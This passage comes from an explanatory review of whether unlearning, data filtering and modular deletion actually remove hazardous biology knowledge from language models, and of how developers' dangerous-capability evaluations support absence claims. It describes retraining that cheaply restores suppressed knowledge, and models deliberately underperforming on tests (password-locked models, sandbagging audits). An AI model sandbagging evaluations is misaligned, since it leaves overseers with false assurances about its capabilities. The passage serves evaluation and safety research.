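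An open-book test supports the first part of this explanation. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, but the models with circuit breaking did badly even though the abstract contained the answer.

The open-book test is also a positive control. It shows that the filtered models can follow questions on this subject and answer them by letter, so their failures without the abstract are fairly good evidence that they lack the facts. A suppressed model fails this control, so its low score is weak evidence about what it has stored.

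A filtered model can still use the missing facts if it gets them from the prompt or a search tool, so showing that its weights lack those facts does not show that a system with search lacks them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with such a tool could search directly, so the model might add little. Circuit breaking stopped a filtered model from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers retrained the model before giving it the abstracts.

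### Had the filtered model simply had less practice?

Filtering might lower a score without removing any relevant fact. If the filter removed documents containing biology quizzes, the model would have less practice with multiple-choice questions, which would partly explain its low score.

To check whether unfamiliarity with the format explained the gap between the unfiltered and weak filter models, the researchers gave them extra multiple-choice training, which raised both scores by only about two points. The gap on the robust questions was 9.7 points before the training and 9.8 after, so unfamiliarity does not explain it. However, the control covered only one of the filtered models and did not include text scoring.

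### Three attempts to bring the knowledge back

In the cleanest retraining test, the researchers trained the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the target subject. The model with circuit breaking soon recovered its biology scores, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The articles did not teach the answers, so the recovery shows that the model with circuit breaking had stored them all along. The filtered models' unchanged scores are evidence that those models had no comparable knowledge to recover.

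Retraining on related text is harder to interpret, because it can teach the missing facts. The researchers trained the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from papers about the target subject. The filtered models resisted this training better than those with circuit breaking in nearly every comparison, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. When judging whether a model lacked the knowledge, how quickly it improves matters more than its final score, because slow improvement looks more like learning the subject for the first time than like recovering suppressed knowledge.

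In the remaining test, O'Brien and colleagues changed the models' activations directly. They searched for a fixed change that made a model answer 32 sample questions correctly, then applied it to the rest of the questions. The filtered models' scores rose surprisingly far in multiple choice but not under text scoring. The researchers suspect that the change gave the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

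Their guess is plausible, because the answers to 32 four-option questions contain only 64 bits of information, far too little to supply hundreds of other answers. Another of their experiments also supports it. They trained filtered models on biology papers that Claude had rewritten to be false, and expected scores to fall, but scores often rose. False papers should not teach correct answers, although the rewriting left some elementary biology intact. Training on them may instead have made the models better at exploiting clues in biological wording.

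But the same pattern could appear if the models had some faint knowledge that only the more sensitive format detects. Testing the models on the answer options alone, with the questions hidden, would help to distinguish these explanations. If the change in activations still raised scores just as much, it must have led the models to use clues in the options.

### Filtering single words

Filtering whole documents is crude because an article about gardening may contain one sentence about a disease, and the developer has to keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In one version, the medical tokens stay in the model's input but the model is not trained to predict them, and in the other, a placeholder replaces them. Their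 models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

They used an unusually wide range of formats, starting with *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts a text of n tokens:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln P(token | preceding tokens)

With placeholders, the largest model's loss on medical text was no better than that of an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

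On two medical exams, the filtered models scored near chance whether the researchers scored the answer letters or the answer text. Both formats gave similar results here, unlike on WMDP-Bio, perhaps because these smaller models were worse at using clues or because the exams contain fewer clues.

Written answers showed a difference between the two filtering methods that the exams had largely hidden. On common health questions, models with token filtering gave correct answers at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Document filtering reduced correct answers much less, even though it had also brought exam scores close to chance. A multiple-choice test can hardly show which of two models knows less when both score near chance. Written answers are an imperfect measure too, because some replies were barely coherent, including one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A low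 grade for such a reply reflects poor command of medical language as well as missing facts.

Before the multiple-choice tests, Rathi and Radford trained the models on about 122,000 general questions, which raised accuracy on similar unseen questions from 23% to 66%. Without that training, the unfiltered model would probably have looked ignorant of medicine too.

A probe could tell medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but it had more trouble separating neurology from infectious disease. The researchers suspect that the models' activations mainly distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text. A probe's success at detecting a subject is therefore not evidence that the model knows facts about it.

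### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Any filter misses some documents. Other methods let the model learn the unwanted material but are designed to keep it in one part of the network, which the developer then removes.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reserves a small share of a model's parameters for the target subject. Texts that a classifier labels as being about that subject update only the reserved parameters, and the model processes some of the other texts with those parameters switched off. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

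This method also catches much of the material that nobody labelled. In an experiment with stories in English and Spanish, the researchers left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they removed the reserved part of the model, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on fewer than one million Spanish tokens. A filter that missed the same 144 million tokens would have let the model learn from all of them.

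The method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate module for each sensitive subject, so a developer can switch subjects on for some users and off for others.

Both methods require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead start from finished models that divide each layer into many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. They add new experts, train only these on hazardous material, and then delete them.

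The evidence behind the absence claims differs considerably:

| Study | Subjects removed | Largest model (parameters) | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Loss, letters, text scoring, written answers |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology, Spanish | 254 million | Loss |
| Roland and colleagues | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, a programming language | 5 billion | Loss |
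| Jin and colleagues | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 35 billion | Multiple choice |

Loss works for models too small to answer questions, which is why Shilov and colleagues used it instead of WMDP. But loss averages over every token, so it can rise even when the model hasn't lost a fact. For example, a model could become worse at predicting the words "The capital of Australia is" and still predict "Canberra" as well as before. Shilov and colleagues checked that the rise in loss was spread across many biology tokens, not concentrated in a few extreme ones. That makes shallow damage less likely, but it doesn't show that any particular fact is missing.

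Loss can also make a model look knowledgeable about something it never saw. Roland and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories, leaving out every story about deadlines. It predicted deadline stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 65% of its training, because it could learn most of what it needed from the other stories. Their modular version, with the relevant module switched off, did as well as an ordinary model at 61%. As with unlearning, the right comparison is a model that never saw the material.

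That comparison casts doubt on some of the lowest multiple-choice scores. After Jin and colleagues removed the experts, their three models scored 30% to 34% on WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored about 40% on the whole test, although they were smaller and had never seen most of the relevant documents. If Jin and colleagues also used the whole test, as their description suggests, their models' lower scores probably reflect damage to how the models handle the subject, not deeper ignorance.

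A likely cause is the light application of RMU at the end of their procedure. In one of the models, Intern-S2, deleting the experts by itself lowered the score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and RMU caused most of the remaining fall to 29.6%. Further training on general instructions, with the life-science material removed, raised the score to 55.0%. The other two models' scores rose less, to 41% and 43%.

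Even so, the method did better than RMU alone, where the same training brought the three models back to between 61% and 82%. But the comparison favours the new method, because Jin and colleagues put the deleted experts back during the further training to absorb any hazardous material, then deleted them again. This shows what happens when the developer continues training. Someone who downloads the finished model would not have those experts to put back.

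### Easy to teach is not the same as already known

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 3 billion parameters to predict the building blocks of proteins instead of words. They left proteins from viruses out of the training data.

The size of the effect again depended on the test. In the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins fell by 0.12 on average, while the same measure for other proteins hardly changed. The score of a probe that predicts which parts of a folded protein touch each other fell by less than three percentage points. Most of the fall in the mutation test came from one family of viruses, the only one for which the researchers could be confident of any decline. This evidence falls well short of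 showing that the model lacks knowledge of viral proteins in general.

Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance and cost at most about $80 in computing time for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long retraining runs in the study by O'Brien and colleagues costs about $50, given a suitable dataset. O'Brien and colleagues expect the dataset to be the main obstacle, noting that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to create.

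Easy retraining makes filtering a weaker safeguard for models whose weights anyone can download. It does not refute the claim that the filtered model lacked the knowledge, though, because the retraining data contained the material that the filter had removed.

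## What do dangerous-capability evaluations say about missing knowledge, and do their formats support it?

Before releasing a powerful model, a developer usually tests whether it could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls such tests frontier capability assessments. Developers use the results to help decide which safeguards to add, who may use the model and whether to publish its weights. A conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability is an absence claim that can affect these decisions.

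### What it means to rule out a capability

Developers judge models against thresholds. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can stand in for the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. OpenAI also has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

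A failed test can't prove that a capability is missing, so developers often treat a model as over the threshold unless they have good evidence that it is below. They then say they cannot "rule out" the capability, which is weaker than saying the model has it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025, it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the High threshold in biology, but applied the matching safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic takes the same approach to CB-1.

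The thresholds also change, so a claim that a model is "below the threshold" should include a date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among that year's changes to the company's policy.

### Knowing facts, using them and helping a person

A dangerous capability is different from dangerous knowledge. In baking, for example, a model might know that too much salt slows yeast, and it might also be able to adapt a recipe in its prompt. Getting a beginner to bake a good loaf is harder, because the beginner may not know what to ask or may describe the dough badly.

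A model can have one of these abilities without the others. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data could use biology abstracts in the prompt even though they had never learned the facts. A model can also know a subject well but still give a beginner little practical help.

Dangerous-capability thresholds concern a model's help with a task. A closed-book test measures only what the model can recall or recognise, so it can't by itself determine whether the model crosses a threshold.

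### What developers tested in 2026

Outsiders learn about these tests mainly from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three of the most detailed system cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other developers published much less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists more than ten biology and chemistry evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek R1. A developer that publishes no tests has given no evidence that its model lacks the capability.

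Testing can vary even within one company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes only automated tests, while the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published five weeks later, also describes tests with people.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for High and Critical biological capabilities. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some of the newer tests, including one in which the model reads about an unpublished experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 such results from seven academics, so the model can't have memorised the answers. The non-profit SecureBio published an outside assessment, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI rated the model High in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2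 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of card | July 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| Automated formats | Multiple choice with images, long multi-step tasks, biological design and prediction | The same | Predicting experimental results, inventing methods, simulated laboratory work |
| Tests with people | None | Expert and non-expert red teaming, team exercise | Not covered by Turner or SecureBio |
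| Version without refusals | Yes, one of several versions tested | Yes, except in the automated CB-2 tests | Yes, in SecureBio's tests |
| Elicitation | Eight attempts per design or prediction task, with 2 to 24 hours of tool use | The same, plus web search and research tools in the tests with people | Several safeguard settings of the same model |
| Conclusion | "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" | "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" | High, the level below Critical |

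OpenAI still uses more conventional questions. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, a test of biological risk knowledge, and multi-select questions on virology. In a multi-select question, the model must mark every correct statement and no incorrect one, which makes lucky guesses much rarer than when it picks one of four options.

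In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold for helping people cause mass harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. This judgment is narrower than a claim that the model lacks knowledge, because a model can give accurate information but not enough of it to make a real difference. Google DeepMind also planned to evaluate further routes by which its models might give meaningful help.

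### Refusals and small changes to a test

SecureBio's report describes a case where refusals could have been mistaken for a missing capability. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the surrounding safety filters switched off, rarely refused the requests in one misuse test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. An evaluator with access only to the updated version would have given it a score of zero, which would have reflected its safeguards rather than its capability.

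Developers therefore often test a *helpful-only* version, which has not learned to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 for the tests with people and for several CB-1 scores. The snapshot still refused or underperformed on a small share of the tasks. Some of its weaknesses also seemed worse than the released model's, which modestly reduced Anthropic's confidence in the result. Evaluators who use a helpful-only version can thus end up testing a somewhat weaker model than the released one.

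Even a technical update to a test can change which model looks more capable. Anthropic updated its multiple-choice virology test to support newer models' reasoning settings. On the old version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic reasonably does not consider these differences meaningful, but if the threshold had been between those scores, a different model would have exceeded it on each version.

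The pass marks can change as well. One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can get past the screening that companies apply to DNA orders. In July, Anthropic defined "high concern" as defeating every screening method for at least one of ten pathogens. In September, it changed the definition to defeating every method for all ten. Anthropic plans to retire the test because it doubts that the results indicate real-world success.

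### When a model passes the tests but stays below the threshold

Mythos 5.1 did well on most of the automated tests. It scored 0.58 on the virology questions, where experts averaged 0.221. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks, both above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic considers notable. It also beat the 90th percentile of 57 skilled human participants at predicting how RNA sequences behave.

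These results can't support a claim that the model lacks knowledge. Anthropic calls the automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for its decision. Its conclusion that the model is below CB-2 depends mostly on what people observed when they worked with the model.

Experts rated how much the model helped on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. With so few reviewers, it is hard to tell whether the third chemist asked for something the model couldn't do or got less out of it than the others did.

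In a separate exercise, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The two teams that included specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the generalists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Every team had the model, so the exercise doesn't measure how much the model added. The only evidence on that is that seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without it.

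Anthropic cites weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, misreadings of the literature and badly calibrated technical advice as evidence that the model does not meet CB-2. Better prompting and software reduced some of these failures, but "the ideation and knowledge gaps remain even with persistent effort". This is the closest Anthropic comes to saying that the model lacks knowledge. The people who observed the gaps had web search and research tools, so they were judging how useful the whole system was, not what the model's weights contain.

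MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed Anthropic's conclusion, criticised the small number of experts and the lack of a third-party check. It also said that the elicitation may have been weak. Anthropic concedes part of this point, saying that even experienced researchers find it difficult to get the most scientific help from a model.

In November, Anthropic again decided that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, was below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but asks what result would have changed the decision. In that model's team exercise, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders also estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans made with Claude Opus 5.5. Without a pass mark set in advance, readers can't tell how close either figure came to changing the decision.

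### One model cleared and another not ruled out

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in the same trial, so their results can be compared directly. Small groups spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Sonnet 4 scored 42% and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. According to its *System card* (2025), Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the level requiring stronger safeguards, so the company added them. It released Sonnet 4 under its ordinary safeguards.

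Sonnet 4 therefore helped people, but less than Opus 4 did. The decision to clear it meant that its help fell below a threshold, not that it lacked the relevant knowledge.

Anthropic's 2026 decision about Opus 5 was less direct because it relied on a comparison with Mythos 5. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and Anthropic ran no trials with people and no dedicated chemical red teaming on Opus 5. Anthropic reasoned that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in practice and had been judged below CB-2. But when Anthropic made that judgment about Mythos 5 in June, it called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

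The evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger came partly from an experiment in which each model had 24 hours to design 30 harmless proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its single run. An early snapshot of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in the other, where it got stuck checking its own work. Three runs is a very small sample, and the failed run is weak evidence of what Opus 5 knows about proteins, because the failure looks like poor use of time, which better instructions or software might fix.

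### The structure of an inability argument

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe several kinds, of which the simplest is an *inability* argument: the system is safe because it could not cause the harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out a template for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Applied to biology, the argument runs roughly as follows:

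1. To contribute to a catastrophe, the model would have to do certain things, such as guide a novice through a difficult procedure.
2. A model that could do those things would pass certain tests.
3. The model fails those tests, even when evaluators elicit its abilities as well as a real attacker could.
4. Nobody will be able to make the released model substantially more capable than the version the evaluators tested.

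The choice of format mainly casts doubt on the second premise. If the test asks for written answers without tools, a model might fail because it can't recall the facts, yet guide the novice well once it can search for them. Passing the test is then not necessary for causing the harm. A model that could help cause the harm can also fail because it refuses to answer, the answer format is unfamiliar, or the grading is wrong.

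Failing a multiple-choice test is stronger evidence that a model lacks the knowledge being tested than failing a harder format, provided the model passes a positive control. Developers could once use such tests to rule out danger from weak models with little effort. But passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous, so developers of stronger models have to use harder, more realistic tests. Models can fail those for many more reasons, such as running out of time, so each failure is weaker evidence that a capability is missing.

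The third premise fails if attackers find a better prompt or build better software than the evaluators did. It could also fail if a model deliberately underperformed during testing.

### Testing what further training could add

The fourth premise is hardest to defend for a model with downloadable weights, because anyone can train it further. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous such training could make them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

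OpenAI researchers trained a version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, while letting the model browse the web. The resulting model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it was not a substantial advance on them.

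This is much stronger evidence about capability than a failed chat question, because the researchers removed refusals, gave the model practice and let it look things up. But a model that searches the web while training and answering could do well without having stored the facts beforehand, so the study can't show which facts gpt-oss knew.

The conclusion also depends on o3 being below the threshold, an absence claim that OpenAI based on its own tests. "Worst case" means the worst that a skilled team achieved with mid-2025 methods. Someone with better data or newer methods might do more with the same weights, which OpenAI can't recall.

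### What official and independent bodies ask for

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to regulating elicitation. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimise the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities. Their elicitation should at least match what realistic attackers could do, for example by fine-tuning the model, improving its prompts or giving it tools and more computing time. Anthropic lists the code among the rules its compliance framework covers.

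Under the code's standard, a released model's refusals would not be enough to show that it lacks some knowledge if an attacker could realistically remove them. The standard does not prescribe a test format, and evaluators might disagree about which attackers are realistic.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, separates real failures from *spurious* ones in its *Guidelines for capability elicitation* (2024). A failure is spurious if modest further work could remove it, as with refusals and formatting mistakes. By this standard, Opus 5's endless checking in the protein experiment might be spurious, and an evaluator would want to try different instructions before treating it as a limit on the model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) also includes standards for evaluators' qualifications and resources.

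Evaluators can measure the effect of elicitation by running the same tasks with and without some improvement, such as a new prompt. The UK government's AI Security Institute published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* in 2025 to make this work more rigorous. If several serious attempts at better elicitation barely raise a score, the evaluator has some reason to think further attempts won't either, but if the latest attempt raised it sharply, the score could probably rise further.

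In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST issued a draft guide to choosing, running and reporting automated tests, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It is useful for the virology questions, but Anthropic's recent claims about CB-2 depend more on expert judgement and team exercises, which the guide does not cover.

### Do high scores exaggerate the danger?

A test may miss dangerous knowledge that a model has, but critics of knowledge tests have the opposite concern, that a model can score well without being much use to anyone who wants to do harm. Laboratory work requires practical skill, and a novice may not notice when a procedure is going wrong.

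An experiment on a harmless medical task shows that models can do far better alone than people do when using them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual sources. Some of the people using models left important details out of their questions, and some did not act on good suggestions.

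*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) provides the most direct evidence in biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The tasks resembled steps in ordinary virus research. Of the novices with models, 5.2% completed the main workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without.

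Those percentages correspond to about four people and five people, so this result is consistent with both a useless model and a fairly useful one. The other measures suggested some benefit. People with models succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on novices from models available in mid-2025, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

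*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and on three of the four tests with expert scores they beat experts who had no model. The two results are compatible because a model can supply most of a written answer, but it can't pipette a liquid, and it can't tell that a cell culture has gone cloudy unless somebody describes it.

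The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. A trial with people can therefore also underestimate a model, because the result depends on how well the participants ask for help. Experienced users might get more from the same model, and newer models that carry out long tasks themselves may need less from the user.

Trials with novices also leave CB-2 largely untested, because that threshold concerns well-resourced teams. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. These are opinions rather than a comparison with a control group, but they suggest larger benefits for trained people than the laboratory trial found for novices.

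## What should an evaluator show before reporting that knowledge is absent?

An evaluator who reports that a model lacks some knowledge should show that the tests would probably have found that knowledge if the model had it. A score alone can't show this. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that treating a benchmark score as evidence of ability assumes some theory of what ability is. A claim of absence relies on assumptions about how often the test detects knowledge, how often a model guesses right, and how many answers the evaluator sampled.

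### How much a failed test shows

After a model fails a test of a fact, the chance that it knows the fact anyway depends on three numbers. One is the chance p that it knew the fact, as judged before the test. Another is the *detection rate* d, the share of known facts that the test detects. The last is the *false-pass rate* f, the share of unknown facts that the model passes by luck or with help from the test. Bayes' rule combines them:

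P(known | failed) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the chance that the model knows the fact but fails the test. The denominator adds the chance that it doesn't know the fact and fails. With even prior odds, a 5% false-pass rate and a detection rate of 70% (the share of known facts that the test detects), the result is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.475), or 24%. With a detection rate of 98%, the result is 2%. The table shows how much the result depends on the prior odds.

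| Chance before the test | 70% detection | 90% detection | 98% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 24% | 10% | 2% |
| 90% | 74% | 49% | 16% |

A 50% prior that the model knows a fact would be far too low for a strong model and a fact from Wikipedia, since the strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts in WikiProfile. It might be too high for a fact that a developer had filtered out of the training data. Readers will disagree about the prior, so evaluators should report the detection and false-pass rates and let readers use their own priors.

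A small positive control gives an imprecise estimate of the detection rate. If a model passes 49 of 50 control facts, the estimate is 98%, but the true rate could be as low as 89%. At that rate, the 2% in the middle row would rise to 10%. To be 95% confident that the detection rate is at least 98%, an evaluator needs the model to pass about 149 control facts without a miss.

The choice of control facts can also bias the estimate. If an evaluator picks facts the model has already stated in chat, a chat test will detect nearly all of them, because the selection left out every fact the model stores but can't easily recall. It is better to choose controls using a different kind of evidence, such as the model's ability to complete the source text, or to teach the model some invented facts. However, a model may store recently taught facts differently from those it learned in its main training.

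### Why failures in several formats do not multiply

Miss rates from different formats can be multiplied only if missing a known fact in one format doesn't make a miss in the others more likely. Suppose this condition holds and a model fails a question in four formats, each of which detects 70% of known facts. The chance of missing a known fact in all four is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. With even prior odds and a 5% false-pass rate in each format, this leaves about a 1% chance that the model knows the fact.

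Different formats often share causes of failure. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes three kinds of factor that can make a model fail despite having the ability: extra task demands, limits on computation before answering, and interference from another process inside the model. One small experimental model filled a blank in a sentence wrongly after a few internal processing steps and correctly after more. An evaluator who allows too little computation could therefore get the same wrong answer in several formats. Training a model to withhold knowledge of a subject can also affect several formats at once.

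Suppose that all four formats miss the same one-fifth of the facts a model knows, and that each format independently detects 87.5% of the rest. Each format still detects 70% overall. But if all four fail to detect a fact, the chance that the model knows it is about 20%, not 1%, and a fifth format that misses the same facts would hardly lower it.

Calderon and colleagues' figures for GPT-5 show that failures on direct and reverse questions coincide more often than chance would predict. For 17.1% of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 failed at least one direct question, and for 26% it failed at least one reverse question. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, both would occur for about 4.4% of the encoded facts, but the reported totals imply about 7.7%.

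The evaluator should run every format on the control facts, which the model has already been shown to know, and count how many the model fails in all formats. If it fails 8 out of 100, the formats together detect 92% of known facts, regardless of each format's separate detection rate. The evaluator should use that 92% in Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that knowledge is absent. Extra formats also give a model more chances to pass by luck. With four formats and a 5% false-pass rate in each, the chance of at least one false pass could be about 19%, so the evaluator should repeat the test when a model passes one format and fails the rest.

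### What a score near chance leaves open

With k as the share of answers a model knows, the correction for guessing on a four-option test is:

k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter model scored 34.7% on the 868 robust WMDP-Bio questions, 9.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing. That gives k = 0.097 / 0.75, so the model knows an estimated 13% of the answers. Given chance variation in the score, k could be from about 9% to 17%.

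The same formula gives an upper limit on how much a model that scores exactly 25% could know. On 868 questions, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 868), or about 1.5 percentage points. The upper 95% limit on accuracy is therefore 27.9%, which corresponds to a k of about 4%, or 33 answers. With the same score on 100 questions, the upper limit on k would be about 11%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 12,800 questions, more than most evaluators could write.

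All of these figures assume pure guessing whenever the model doesn't know the answer. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) recommends measuring the real guessing rate with a *negative control*, a version of the test that takes away the thing being tested and keeps everything else the same. If that rate is g, the correction becomes:

k = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g)

Three larger models scored between 27% and 34% on the robust questions when they saw only the options. If the filtered model used clues as well as they did, the estimated share of answers it knows would fall from 13% to between 1% and 11%. The filtered model is smaller and probably uses clues less well, so the right correction is uncertain. Tempting wrong options would raise the estimate, to about 18% if they held the guessing rate to 20%.

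### What repeated wrong answers leave open

When a model writes its own answers, an evaluator can sample several replies to the same question. If none of n independent samples is right, the highest success rate per sample that remains compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is:

highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Samples without a success | Highest success rate per sample |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
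| 8 | 31% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A model that answers correctly 31% of the time will fail all eight of eight attempts about one time in 20. Eight failures are therefore enough to show that a model doesn't *usually* give the right answer, but far too few to show that it *never* does. At a success rate of 0.3%, someone who drew 1,000 answers would get about three correct ones, though they would still need a way to recognise them.

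Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that evaluators at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) typically generate five answers per question and average the grades. They note that for some risks the best answer may be more informative than the average. The best answer is usually more informative for a claim that knowledge is absent, because one right answer that isn't a lucky guess refutes the claim.

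The calculation applies only to the prompt and settings the evaluator used. At a temperature of zero, repeated samples are normally identical and add no information. Even a thousand samples from a badly worded prompt can't show whether the model would answer correctly with a better one.

### Positive controls in published work

Some researchers have built models with hidden abilities to test elicitation methods. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They knew the ability was there, so they could measure how much of it further training recovered without the password.

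When researchers deliberately hid a model's abilities, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred examples. Training on examples that were often wrong recovered less, however many the researchers used. If an evaluator retrains a model on a handful of multiple-choice questions and sees no improvement, that is therefore only weak evidence that the knowledge is absent. Even a method that recovers deliberately hidden abilities may fail elsewhere, because these may be easier to recover than abilities that are hard to reach for other reasons.

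Evaluators can check their methods on the public models with planted secrets that Cywiński and colleagues built. They can also test themselves, as one team did in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). The team had to identify which of five models other researchers had trained to underperform on tests, and it misjudged three of the five even when it could train the models.

A reference model can sometimes serve as an unplanned positive control. Casademunt and colleagues compiled their list of facts about censored subjects from GPT-4.1 mini's answers, but a typical answer from that model mentioned only 82% of the relevant facts. In ordinary chat, Qwen3 32B mentioned 45%. Evaluators should measure its shortfall against 82%, not 100%, because even an uncensored model omits some facts it can produce.

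A positive control can be faulty. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test of whether features found in a model's activations affect its predictions. As a positive control, the researchers removed a direction that should have damaged the prediction of a particular word, then checked whether the test detected this. It did so 79% of the time in one setting and every time in another. In a third setting it did so only 7% of the time, but the researchers set that result aside as a failure of the control, because the removal usually damaged other predictions more than the intended one.

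### A procedure for testing an absence claim

Some of these steps come from published guidance, and others are inferences from the calculations and experiments. The basis for each step is given alongside it. The steps have not been tested together.

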